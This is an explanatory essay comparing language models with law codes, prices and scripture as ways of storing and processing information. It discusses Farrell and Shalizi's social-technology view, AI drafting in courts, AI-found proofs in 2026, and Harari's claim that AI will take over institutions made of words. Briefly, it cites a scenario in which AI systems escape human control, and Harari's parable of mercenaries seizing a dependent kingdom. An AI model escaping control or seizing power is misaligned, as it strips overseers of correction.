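# AI as infrastructure for storing and processing societal information

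## How societies store and process information, and what language models add

Societies keep much of what they know outside any one person's head, in law codes, land registers, account books, market prices, archives and sacred texts. People who never meet can use this information, and institutions govern who may add to it, work on it and pass it on. An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and expectations, such as law or banking; a particular court or bank is an organisation that works by those rules. In the 2020s, language models, which are AI systems trained on large bodies of text to predict and produce text, began to handle the same material. Lawyers, judges, investors, officials and religious believers now use them to look things up, summarise, draft and advise. People who study this change disagree about whether the models will supplement or replace the older institutions, and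 whether a society that relies on the models will still catch its own mistakes.

Older institutions store, process and transmit information. Storing keeps it available over time, processing turns it into something new, such as a verdict or a price, and transmitting brings the result to people who can act on it. A system can do one of these well and another badly. A sealed archive can store records for centuries without transmitting them to anyone. A market price reaches thousands of traders in a second, but they can't tell from the price alone why it moved.

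### A legal code, a price and a scripture

In a common-law country such as England, statutes and published judgments store the law. Statutes set out general rules, and in judgments, judges explain how they applied the rules to particular disputes. Courts process this information when a judge applies a rule to the facts of a case. Under the doctrine of precedent, a higher court's reasoning binds lower courts in later, similar cases, so each of its decisions also adds to the stored law. Official publication and lawyers' advice transmit the law. Only the legislature can reword a statute, and only a sufficiently senior court can overrule a precedent.

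A party who thinks the judge ruled wrongly can appeal. Appeal is a self-correcting mechanism, a standing procedure by which an institution finds and repairs its own errors. Correction can be very slow. The US Supreme Court upheld racially segregated railway carriages in *Plessy v. Ferguson* in 1896 and did not reject the same doctrine for public schools until *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954.

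Legal codes leave out much of how local customs work. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes a composite village, drawn from his reading and fieldwork in Southeast Asia, where families redistribute the cropland every seven years. When a storm fells a tree there, the trunk belongs to the family that planted it, the branches go to the immediate neighbours, and any poorer villager may take the leaves and twigs. Writing all this into law would take endless clauses, and the finished code would freeze customs that villagers adjust all the time. Under Napoleon, a French deputy named Lalouette proposed a similar plan, which never passed, to collect and classify rural practices and decree them as law. Because practice varied from farm to farm, somebody would have had to choose which version to write down, and local notables could have had their own preferences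 made law.

States mostly did the opposite and simplified the land to suit the paperwork. They replaced complicated shared rights with individual ownership and drew cadastral maps, which show every parcel and link it to a register of owners who owe the tax. Scott calls the result legibility, meaning that an official who has never visited the place can read it from an office. The map omits the gleanings, rabbits and mushrooms that people also took from a wheat field, and it goes out of date as families divide land and build roads. Clerks mark the changes on the map until it becomes unreadable, and surveyors then draw a new one.

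A market price can be useful while containing far less information than a map. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek observed that nobody holds all the knowledge an economy runs on. Much of it concerns temporary local circumstances, such as a half-empty ship, an idle machine or a surplus in a warehouse. He argued that statistics cannot give a central planner this knowledge because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter.

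Hayek used tin to illustrate how prices get round the problem. When a new use for tin turns up or a source of supply disappears, the few people who know about it directly change what they buy and sell, and the price rises. Other users economise or turn to substitutes, which become scarcer in turn, and the adjustment spreads until tens of thousands of people are using less tin. Hardly any of them know what happened, and Hayek thought it very significant that they did not need to know.

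Prices mainly process and transmit information, while ledgers store it by recording who paid what to whom. The two are corrected differently. Nobody has the authority to correct a free market price, but anyone can influence it by trading. Arbitrageurs, for example, profit by buying a commodity where its price is low and selling it where the price is high, which narrows the gap. A bookkeeper who finds a mistake in a ledger usually adds a correcting entry instead of erasing the mistake, so that both stay visible. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction twice, as a debit and a credit, and totals that don't match reveal an error. An invented sale entered on both sides will still balance, which is why auditors compare the books with evidence from outside the firm, such as bank statements.

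Hayek thought the great merit of prices was that they carry so little information, though he granted that they work less well as they become rigid and that the adjustments are never perfect. He says less about the harm that prices can leave out. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, point out that prices may omit harms to third parties, such as carbon emissions, and that adding this harm to the price through a carbon tax requires state action. Traders acting on the price alone have no reason to account for the omitted harm.

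A canonical scripture is almost purely a way to store information. Jewish congregations read the Torah, the first five books of the Hebrew Bible, from a handwritten scroll whose wording nobody has authority to change. A scroll with a wrong letter is unfit for public reading until a scribe repairs it, and medieval scholars called the Masoretes left notes counting unusual word forms so that copyists could check their work. A rule that turns out badly cannot be corrected this way, because the text cannot be amended. The Torah cancels debts every seventh year, and by the first century BCE lenders were refusing to lend as the year approached. According to the Mishnah, an early collection of rabbinic law, the sage Hillel changed the practice but not the verse by instituting a document that handed debts over to a court, where the cancellation did not apply.

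In this case, all the processing is interpretation, which requires teachers. The scroll has consonants but no vowel signs, so a reader has to learn the pronunciation, and sometimes the meaning, from someone who knows them. Some books were left out of the canon, including the Book of Enoch, which survives complete only because Ethiopian Christians kept it. Unlike law, a closed scripture has no procedure for revising itself, a contrast that the historian Yuval Noah Harari emphasizes in his history of information networks.

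These systems can work only because they leave things out. They rely on coarse-graining, which means summarizing something complex by keeping some of its features and discarding the rest. Farrell and his co-authors put language models in the same family as prices and government statistics. Scott gives an example of how simplification helps in an essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road. People in Guilford call it the Durham Road, but people in several other towns use that name for different roads. The local names work in everyday use, but someone injured in a crash who calls for an ambulance from "the Durham Road" could mean any of several roads. The state's maps avoid this ambiguity by labeling the road between Durham and Guilford Route 77.

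Summaries do harm when people rebuild the world to fit them. France taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, as a proxy for size, so peasants built houses with fewer openings, which did lasting damage to their health. German foresters measured woodland by its timber yield, then planted forests for little but timber, with a single species in straight rows. The first crop grew very well, and the damage from clearing away everything else became obvious only after they had planted the second. One crop could take eighty years to mature. By Scott's account, then, an institution can run all its checks for several generations without detecting an omission.

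### How a language model stores and produces text

Developers begin with a network containing billions of numbers, the weights, set more or less at random. Software cuts the training text into words and pieces of words, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Probabilities for single words add up to a model of whole passages because of a standard identity:

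P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

In words, the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of each word given all the words before it.

After each guess, the software computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the word that came next. If the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the network assigned "Canberra" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6. The software then calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the penalty, and adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. After training on many texts that mention Canberra, the network might assign the word a probability of 0.95, which reduces the penalty to about 0.05. Developers repeat this process over a large part of the text on the internet, then adjust the weights further using people's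 ratings of the model's answers.

The sentence about Canberra survives only as slight changes to a great many weights, which also carry the traces of every other text. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls facts held in this way parametric knowledge. Users retrieve them by asking questions. Models are more likely to reproduce text that is repeated often in training. A famous psalm that occurs thousands of times may come out word for word, while a county court's judgment that occurs once probably will not. As Farrell and colleagues note, models tend to be most accurate about situations common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones.

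To answer a question, the model computes probabilities for the next piece of text. A program then picks one piece, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Because this process creates the answer only after someone asks, storage and processing are hard to separate, unlike in a courthouse, where the statute sits on the shelf whether or not a judge is reading it.

Retrieval separates storage from processing again. The system first searches a collection of documents outside the model, copies the most relevant passages into the model's input, and then has the model write an answer. The documents stay in the collection with their dates and names, and anyone who can open them can compare them with the answer. The model still writes the answer itself, so it can misread or stray from a passage, and the search can miss an important document.

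An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, such as searching, writing, buying or filing. A program gives the model the goal, carries out the action named in the model's output, adds the result to the model's input, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished. The system can therefore write to society's records as well as read them. Marchal and colleagues use the term "epistemic AI agent" only for systems that pursue knowledge goals without sustained human input and actively shape the information around them. One role they foresee is an archivist that reorganises repositories on its own and so affects what people can still find.

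### The model and the written record

A language model's weights can be stored unchanged like any document, but people consult its answers, which vary with the wording of the question and change when the company hosting the model replaces it. Even two people who ask a chatbot the same question may get different answers, because the program usually picks among likely words partly by chance, whereas everyone who opens the same statute sees the same words. An operator can remove the chance and, with more effort, control the small differences in computer arithmetic that also alter answers, but ordinary users of a hosted model generally cannot. Judges reading the same statute can also reach different rulings, but anyone else can read the exact words they disagree about.

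Language models differ most from older records in provenance, the traceable origin of a piece of information and the record of changes to it. A judgment cites earlier judgments, and a title deed can refer back to the deed before it. An answer that a model produces from its weights alone has no such chain, because training on thousands of documents adjusted the same weights. Researchers with access to the training data can only estimate which texts influenced an output. A model can also generate a convincing citation without looking up a source, and the cited work may not exist.

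A constitution names the body that can amend a statute, but in practice a model's weights can be changed by whoever has the file and can afford the training. Techniques exist for editing a single fact in the weights, though the edit may not change what follows from that fact. For example, a model edited to name a new prime minister may still name the old one's spouse when asked who the prime minister is married to. Anyone can apply to correct an entry in a land register, and if the application succeeds, everyone who looks afterwards finds the correction. A user who argues with a chatbot may well get it to change its answer, but this doesn't change the weights, so the next person to ask gets the old answer.

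Retrieval closes much of this distance because the documents it draws on keep their dates, authors and amendment procedures. Written records can still be wrong, even when they are fixed, traceable and reproducible. When reformers in tsarist Russia pressed peasants to merge their scattered strips of land into single farms, some peasants registered the merger and went on farming the strips as before. Scott calls this the gap between facts on paper and facts on the ground. Even so, a register provides a definite entry that people can point to and an office that has to respond.

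### When a system becomes infrastructure

Infrastructure is a system that many activities depend on, that users seldom notice while it works, and that is hard to replace. This definition draws heavily on *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996), which argues that infrastructure is a relation between a system and the people who use it. For example, the water supply is infrastructure to a cook making dinner, but to a plumber it is the thing being worked on. The paper also notes that infrastructure grows on top of what already exists, that people learn it as part of joining a group, and that it becomes visible when it breaks.

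The Worm Community System was well designed and well liked, but it did not become infrastructure for its field. It was software for about 1,400 biologists who studied a tiny worm, and its designers worked closely with some of them. Star and Ruhleder interviewed and observed more than 100 of the biologists. Most said they liked the system, but most had not adopted it. Some turned instead to the World Wide Web, which was then new.

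*Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI arguably already qualifies as infrastructure because it has broad social impact, plays an essential role in daily life and needs collective management. Its examples include credit approval, job screening and welfare administration. However, the need for collective management is a view about how people ought to govern a system, and it doesn't show that anyone depends on that system. Much of the software that scores credit or screens applicants is also not a language model. The paper makes a better case for giving the public a say in AI than for the extent of present dependence, which is determined by who would be stuck if the models stopped working.

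### Assistance, delegation and displacement

Reliance on AI comes in degrees, and a single motion in a civil court can show three of them.

When AI is used for assistance, it writes drafts and leaves the decisions to people. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court gave about half a dozen civil judges access to Learned Hand, a tool that summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings. Judges in the pilot must review and edit a draft before they adopt it (Los Angeles Times, *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, 2026). The tool runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (CalMatters, *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, 2026). Its drafts link to the case law they cite, so a judge can check them against the record.

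In delegation, AI decides and people may review. No source describes the Los Angeles pilot working that way, but existing court procedure would need little change to allow it. Rule 3.1308 of the California Rules of Court (2026) lets a court post its tentative ruling as late as 3 p.m. on the court day before a hearing, and gives the parties until 4 p.m. to say that they want to argue. In Merced County, the tentative ruling becomes the ruling unless a party gives that notice or the court has asked for argument, according to Merced County Superior Court's *Tentative Rulings* page. If a court with this procedure posted the software's drafts unread, the AI would decide the motion, and the parties might have only an hour to review the decision and ask to argue.

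In displacement, the AI's output itself counts as the law, price or doctrine. For the same motion, the software's text would be the ruling without any judge or court adopting it, and later litigants could cite it as authority. Even the unread draft in the delegation example is not displacement, because it binds the parties only because the court issued it.

Whether an AI draft assists a judge or takes over the decision depends on what the judge does with it in private. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, told the Los Angeles Times that a tentative position greatly influences judges who have not yet formed their own, and that this is already true when a human clerk writes it. Another county judge, who has not used the tool, similarly said that a draft becomes a reference point even for a judge who rejects it. Neither offered measurements. A judge could also skip the review. Reason's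 *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026) reports a ruling that a judge accused of doing so was immune from suit. In Los Angeles, the court's chief executive said that state rules require judges to consider disclosing their use of generative AI but do not require them to disclose it, so a litigant may be unable to tell whether a judge wrote a ruling, edited it or only signed it.

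## The view that AI is a social technology like markets and bureaucracies

In a March 2025 paper in *Science*, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans put language models in the same class as markets, bureaucracies and elections. All are social technologies, meaning systematic ways of organising relations among people. The paper rejects the view, common in public argument about AI, that models are developing into minds that will end up either serving people or getting rid of them. On the paper's view, someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters went into the training text, and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

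Farrell and Shalizi have since developed the argument, and in 2026 they applied it in detail to bureaucracy. They start from the ideas of Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, political science and computer science, and who wrote some of the first AI programs.

### Limited minds and the summaries they need

Simon's premise was bounded rationality. He thought the world was too complicated, and human attention too scarce, for people to weigh every option and choose the best one, as standard economic theory assumes they can. Instead, they settle for an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Institutions help by dividing up the thinking. Farrell sets out this part of Simon's work in a 2025 talk, *Understanding AI as a social technology*. Markets divide up the thinking through prices, as Hayek had argued. Simon thought of firms and government offices, too, as vast distributed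 computers, and he observed that uncertainty often leads societies to use these organizations instead of markets.

Simon took the comparison with computers literally. By January 1956 he and Allen Newell had designed a program for proving theorems in logic, but their computer had not arrived. As Shalizi recounts in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), they copied the subroutines onto index cards and handed them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one step whenever a higher-level routine called for it, and the group proved the theorems.

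Members of a small group can keep track of one another by simple means. Macaques exchange signals of submission, which give the troop a rough shared ranking of who would beat whom, and villagers gossip. Millions of strangers need cruder, more impersonal summaries, such as prices and election results. An election result reduces the opinions of a whole electorate to a list of winners. Farrell and Shalizi count all of these as coarse-grainings, and they count a language model as a coarse-graining of its training text.

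Shalizi's account of how models work shows where they discard information. Hardly any prompt occurs word for word in the training text, so to give a sensible answer, the model has to treat a new prompt like similar passages in that text. In doing so, it ignores some of the differences between cases. No one chose which differences it ignores, and they are hard to list.

People who act on a summary tend to neglect what it leaves out. Farrell and colleagues point out that before 2008, central banks relied on a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. Summaries also shift power, because some people gain from the omissions and others lose.

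### Grain grades in nineteenth-century Chicago

Farrell and Shalizi illustrate the shift of power with a case from the historian William Cronon. A national grain market could work only if buyers knew what they were getting without inspecting each load. Traders in Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that distant buyers could order by grade. Every honest member of the market gained something from this.

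The owners of grain elevators, large warehouses that bought from farmers, made extra money by mixing wheat of different grades. Suppose the top grade allowed up to 3 per cent dirt (the figures are invented). One farmer brings wheat with 1 per cent dirt and gets the top price. Another brings wheat with 4 per cent and gets the lower price. The elevator mixes the two loads in equal parts and sells the mixture, which has 2.5 per cent dirt, at the top price. The first farmer earned nothing for exceeding the standard, the second got the lower price for narrowly missing it, and the elevator kept the difference between the two prices on the second load.

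Farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how, because the unfairness was in the technical details of a measuring system. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to cause similar grievances that are even harder to explain. People could at least argue about where to draw the line between two grades of wheat, but they may have no words for the distinctions a model leaves out. A group of benefit claimants, for example, could do badly for years with only a sense that something was wrong.

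Earlier social technologies acquired checks. Farrell and colleagues list editors, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance and securities regulation for markets. They add that people inside and outside each system had to fight for these checks. Fighting for a check is difficult when nobody can describe the harm it should prevent.

### Rare cases

Models are expected to do worst on rare or new cases because training lowers the average prediction penalty over an enormous amount of text. If a kind of case makes up one part in 100,000 of that text, cutting its penalty by 2 improves the average by 0.00002. Cutting the penalty by only 0.001 on a kind of case that makes up a tenth of the text improves the average by 0.0001, five times as much. So when a model can't make both improvements, training favours the common case. A bigger model can make both more often, which weakens the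 argument, though how much is not clear from the arithmetic alone. Farrell and Shalizi also worry that a model may give no signal when a case is unlike those in its training text.

In government, rare cases are often informative. Agencies invite public comments on their plans partly to hear about problems they had not thought of. Daniel Berliner, a political scientist, argues that language models are good at sorting thousands of comments into themes but poor at noticing a single comment that raises something new. The computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein argue that a front-line official who meets a borderline case may come to understand the policy better, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it already has, sometimes with misplaced confidence. Berliner was writing in 2024 and Alkhatib and Bernstein in 2019, so neither argument is based on tests of current models.

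### Why trade-offs resist optimisation

Some writers expect AI to replace officials outright. Bullock, Hammond and Krier, for example, think a sufficiently general system could largely remove the limits on attention that Simon described. These writers tend to picture a bureaucracy as a chain of command in which orders get distorted on the way down. Farrell and Shalizi reply that carrying out orders is only part of the job, because the orders usually conflict.

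Their example, from Simon and two co-authors, is a New Deal agency that had to give the unemployed immediate help and also stimulate the wider economy. Suppose one programme scores 8 out of 10 for immediate help and 3 for stimulus, while another scores 4 and 7. If immediate help gets a weight of w, the two programmes are worth

8w + 3(1 − w) and 4w + 7(1 − w).

The first is better when w is above one half, and the second when w is below it. A better forecasting system can correct the four scores but cannot determine w, because w expresses how much one group's needs should count against another aim. In practice, officials settle such weights repeatedly and at every level, mostly by bargaining with other offices. Farrell and Shalizi take the point about bargaining from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that explicit central direction might be only a small part of how organisations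 coordinate.

Even with more data or a better model, somebody or something still has to choose the weight w. A model asked to balance the two aims will produce an answer that implies some weight, and a busy office may simply adopt that answer. Farrell and Shalizi object that there is no general way to measure whether the model balanced the aims well. The same is true of officials, but a minister has to answer for them. The argument therefore works better as a reason to keep these choices with people than as a prediction that people will keep them.

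### A hesitant bet about control

Farrell and Shalizi are more tentative about whether AI will give those at the top more control. They make what they call a hesitant bet that bureaucracies equipped with language models will be less controllable than critics fear and enthusiasts hope. Part of the reason is that people can't bias a model with much precision if they don't know quite how it condenses text.

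Subordinates will also resist. Senior Chinese officials have judged provincial ones by statistics such as economic growth, and provincial officials responded by doctoring the figures. If senior officials switch to reports written by a model, provincial officials can still influence the model, because their offices write many of the documents it uses. Repression also makes dissent harder to predict, a problem the political scientist Eddie Yang has studied. A state that punishes open dissent has few examples of it to use as data.

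These are mostly inferences from how older institutions behaved. A ruler who cannot control an opaque model precisely may still be able to control it crudely, and that can be enough. The same opacity makes it hard for a citizen to show that the model treated her unfairly, and she has far fewer resources than the ruler.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect institutions to shape AI more than the reverse, but their argument is about speed. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* is often contrasted with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which companies use AI to speed up AI research until the systems escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor think this acceleration would run into bottlenecks outside the laboratory that better technical design cannot remove. Farrell's talk repeats one of their examples, air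 traffic control, much of which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology because rebuilding procedures and organisations around anything newer is so hard.

In a later guide to the essay, they denied that their message was "nothing to see here". They expect AI, like cars and social media, to have large effects that nobody could work out from the technology alone, so they want societies to build systems that can absorb a range of shocks. Farrell agrees with them about the slowness but complains that they say little about what the effects will be. He also gives a more political reason for the delay: new technology forces organisations to change, and people fight over which changes to make and who will benefit.

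The Los Angeles court pilot fits this view, since the court gave a capable drafting tool to only a few judges, who still made the decisions. But a lawyer or an official with a chatbot subscription can move much faster, because they don't have to wait for an institution to reorganise. Such informal use can spread widely before any procedure changes.

### The proofs of 2026

None of this depends on a further claim that Farrell and colleagues made in 2025, that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that "scaling will not change this". Scaling means giving existing designs more data and computing power. By intelligent agents they meant beings that act on a changing world, build and revise their own models of it, and design new goals. They still hoped that large models might contribute to discovery by revealing unsuspected connections between fields.

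Shalizi was blunter when writing alone. He denied that models are agents, reasoners or planners, and said they offer stored intellect rather than creative intelligence. The distinction comes from the historian Jacques Barzun, who illustrated it with the alphabet, which millions of people learn but could never have invented. Shalizi thought worrying about models becoming uncontrollable intelligences made about as much sense as nightmares about library card catalogues going feral.

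Unlike a card catalogue, an AI model can prove a theorem that is not in the texts it draws on. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof, found by an internal Claude model, of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day.

The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities with almost identical formulas. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both add up one product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives some of the products a minus sign. A 13 × 13 matrix has more than six billion of these products, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. The minus signs make it possible to calculate the determinant without writing out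 every product, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, explains the formal version. Roughly, VP is the class of polynomials that additions and multiplications can build in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. VNP contains exponentially long sums of such polynomials. The permanent belongs to VNP and is as hard as anything in it, so VP and VNP differ exactly when the permanent lies outside VP. Anthropic's proof shows that an n × n permanent needs at least

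2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

steps, for some positive constant c and all large n. Any fixed power nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), taking logarithms to base 2, and c(log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes k log n whatever the value of k. No polynomial number of steps is enough.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both companies also published their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Aaronson considers this a higher standard than journals normally demand. In September 2025, he still thought a model could help a stuck expert but almost certainly could not write a whole research paper that was correct and good.

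The proof can be read as very skilled retrieval of existing knowledge. Fortnow describes it as adapting a tool of the mathematician Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases. A rank argument handles one case. The other is handled by diagonalisation, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list and which Aaronson calls the oldest trick in the book. These methods were all already in the literature, but human mathematicians also work with inherited tools. Anthropic's proof uses essentially none of the algebraic geometry behind the best-known human plan of attack, Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni's geometric complexity theory. If stored intellect can produce such a proof, contrasting it with creative intelligence no longer helps much in predicting what a model will be unable to do.

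Aaronson reports that on the same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song also posted an algorithm that finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network. It runs in time proportional to the network's size and doesn't use randomness. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades. The three wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas, which they then verified and simplified.

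Matrix multiplication advanced even further. Bill Gasarch (2026), in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, recalls that in August the best known method took about n^2.37117 steps for n × n matrices, and that in October OpenAI lowered the exponent to 2.25. He suspected that 2.25 might be the limit, but it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it, which OpenAI did in November. The Czech news site Root.cz reports in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that several of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors. This suggests that AI is producing general mathematical tools as well as answers.

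Experts disagree about how far this will go. Fortnow sees no technique in the new proof that could handle the full power of ordinary computation, and he considers the more famous P versus NP question still far out of reach for both people and machines. Root.cz quotes a later post in which Aaronson said he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

The claim about agents is harder to test because the meaning of "agent" has shifted. Agents exist in the everyday sense of systems that take many steps toward a goal. According to NDTV, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had worked largely on its own for 11 days to produce a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. OpenAI now sells an always-on agent called Dots, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in his newsletter *AI #188*. But the mathematical results are little evidence that AI systems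 design new goals, because people had posed Valiant's conjecture and the other problems long before.

Farrell and his co-authors could also point out that these systems are more than scaled-up versions of the 2025 designs. Developers have increasingly trained models by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check, and Lean provides the test of truth that the 2025 paper said models lack. This may support the paper's claim about scaling, but it does less to support its advice to treat agents as a hypothetical matter for later and move the debate elsewhere.

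### How much survives

Most of the thesis does not depend on the claim about agents. Summaries still leave things out, the omissions still help some people at others' expense, and mathematical ability does not determine the weight w. Farrell and Shalizi separated the two claims in May 2026, when they wrote that AI's summaries would remain lossy even if something close to general AI produced them.

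The expectation that models fail on novel cases is too broad, since a model has answered a mathematical question that had been open for 47 years. But mathematics is unusual in that a computer can easily reject every wrong attempt, so a model can fail many times before it succeeds. A benefits office has no such check. When a claimant's circumstances are new to the model, a wrong decision can look just like a right one until the claimant complains. The warning about rare cases therefore still applies to institutions where errors are hard to detect, though it now needs evidence from current models.

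The comparison with markets and bureaucracies has changed the most. In the 2025 account, people supply the new ideas and decisions, and social technologies organise and pass them on. Unlike prices or filing systems, AI agents can also take over some of what people do, such as placing an order or drafting a permit. Simon's framework has room for this, since he had his own family act out a computer program and cared little whether a person or a machine performed each step. Whether a person or a machine does the work matters much more in a government office, because a clerk could notice that a case was odd and refuse to pass it on.

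## The view that AI will take over institutions made of words

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI differs from every earlier information technology because it can make decisions itself, while printing presses and radio sets left every decision to people. Farrell and Shalizi see AI as one more social technology alongside markets and bureaucracies. Harari thinks it is more like a new member of these institutions that can do the work of a clerk or a banker on its own.

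### Truth, order and the repair of mistakes

Harari begins by attacking what he calls the naive view of information, that enough information leads to truth, and truth to both power and wisdom. He grants that this sometimes happens. Across two generations of Goethe's family, only three of twelve children reached adulthood. By 2020, 95.6 per cent of the world's children lived past their fifteenth birthday, which required doctors to collect and share enormous amounts of medical data. But delusions held together Nazi Germany and the Stalinist Soviet Union, which were also powerful networks, and Harari insists that neither was bound to fail.

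Harari says the defining feature of information is "connection rather than representation" (quoted in Wink, 2025). A large group has to get some facts right, for example to build bridges that stay up. It also needs enough shared belief that strangers will follow the same rules, and a false story can sometimes create this order better than a true one. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* explains that falsehoods can be simple, while the truth is complicated and uncomfortable.

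Stories came first in his history, and they let strangers who knew the same story cooperate. A story is a bad way to record who owes how much tax, so kingdoms also needed documents, and officials to write and file them. Holy books combined stories and documents. The Bible's stories were essential to the Christian Church, but the Bible would not have existed if church officials had not selected, edited and distributed the texts. Believers then treated the Bible as infallible.

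Harari cares most about whether a network has strong self-correcting mechanisms. He contrasts the Catholic Church, whose mechanisms he calls weak, with the sciences, which reward people for exposing errors. Scientists also resist unwelcome findings, as the California Review of Books' *Nexus* points out, but new theories are usually accepted eventually. Weak mechanisms can allow disasters such as the early modern witch hunts, but strong ones can destabilise a network from within. Harari calls the Church perhaps the most successful institution in history, possibly because its mechanisms were weak. If he is right, an institution's survival is poor evidence that it gets things right.

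His contrast between the Bible and the US Constitution is too simple. He argues, according to a summary on the technical writing blog I'd Rather Be Writing, that both tolerated slavery but only the Constitution had a procedure for amending itself. Americans did not use that procedure to abolish slavery until 1865, after a civil war, so a formal procedure can go unused for decades. Interpretation can also repair a good deal without an amendment, as Hillel's way around the cancellation of debts shows.

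Harari argues that AI is the first technology that can make decisions and create ideas by itself. A bomb does not choose its target, and a gramophone cannot compose. Computers, he writes, already decide who gets a mortgage, a job or a prison sentence. "Decide" is a little loose, because a bank chose to rely on the software and could stop, but the applicant gets the same refusal either way. By Harari's own standard, it matters whether she can get a wrong refusal found and reversed. He thinks dictators also have reason to worry, because they control their officials through terror, which does not work on software.

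### The Davos argument

Harari went further in January 2026, telling the World Economic Forum in Davos that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). His examples were law, books and religion, especially religions based on scripture. No human can read and remember every Jewish book, but an AI easily can, so he asked what happens to a religion of the book when its greatest expert is a machine.

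Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. AI puts words in order better than many people do, and will soon do it better than almost anyone.
2. Law, books and the scriptural religions are made of words.
3. Whoever is best at putting words in order will end up in charge of whatever is made of them.
4. So AI will take over law, books and the scriptural religions.

The conclusion requires premise 3, which Harari did not state. He also hedged more than the press coverage suggested. He said that if thinking means putting words in order, AI already thinks better than many people, and that if laws are made of words, AI will take over the legal system. The Christian Post's headline, *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026), omits these conditions.

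Premise 1 is strong. The neuroscientist Irene Tracey, who chaired the session, didn't dispute it, but she objected that people may still prefer human work, just as they watch Olympic sprinters even though machines are faster. Harari replied by asking whether she would follow a human financial adviser with a moving life story or an AI with better advice. Their examples involve things people value for different reasons. A reader may want a novel because a particular person wrote it, while an investor mostly wants the return. Someone in court wants the ruling both to be correct and to come from someone entitled to give it.

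The trouble with premise 2 is the phrase "made of", because institutions also depend on things other than words. An eviction order consists of words, but it empties a flat only if the tenant accepts it or a bailiff changes the locks. It also has to be signed by someone who holds the office of judge. Religion also has non-verbal parts. Orthodox Jewish communal prayer, for example, requires ten men to be present, and a chatbot doesn't count as one even if it knows the whole liturgy. A reply to Harari in the online journal Public Discourse (2026) criticizes him for reducing Judaism to language when it also rests on embodiment, memory, authority and community. Harari partly agrees. He told the audience that every religion and legal system contains a struggle between the letter and the spirit, and that people's place in future would depend on how much they value what words can't express.

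Premise 3 is the weakest. Public Discourse lists a form of it, that authority follows expertise, among Harari's hidden assumptions. A law professor may know far more about a statute than the trial judge, but the judge's reading binds the parties. In a similar case in the Talmud, Rabbi Eliezer argued alone against his colleagues over whether an oven was ritually pure. He called on heaven to support him, and a heavenly voice declared him right. Rabbi Joshua answered that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority ruled against Eliezer. Rabbis could presumably overrule a language model on a point of law too.

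A less dramatic version of the argument is still plausible. Judges and rabbis could keep their offices but sign rulings written by a machine, until hardly any of the reasoning was their own. Harari came close to this version when he predicted that most of the words in people's minds would soon originate in a machine. He offered no evidence from courts or congregations to show how far judges and believers have gone in that direction.

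Harari's speech also undercuts premise 3. He closed by asking leaders whether they would recognise AIs as legal persons, able to own property and sue. New Zealand has granted that status to rivers and India to certain gods, but human trustees make decisions for them, whereas an AI could make its own. If skill with words were enough to take over the courts, it would hardly matter whether parliaments granted AIs legal personhood. Harari clearly thinks it matters a great deal, and in *Nexus* he insists that the future depends on human choices.

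He also told the partly legendary story of Vortigern, a British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that the Britons were rich, weak and divided, and took the country. They could do this because the Britons had come to depend on them for defence, and they did it without relying on words.

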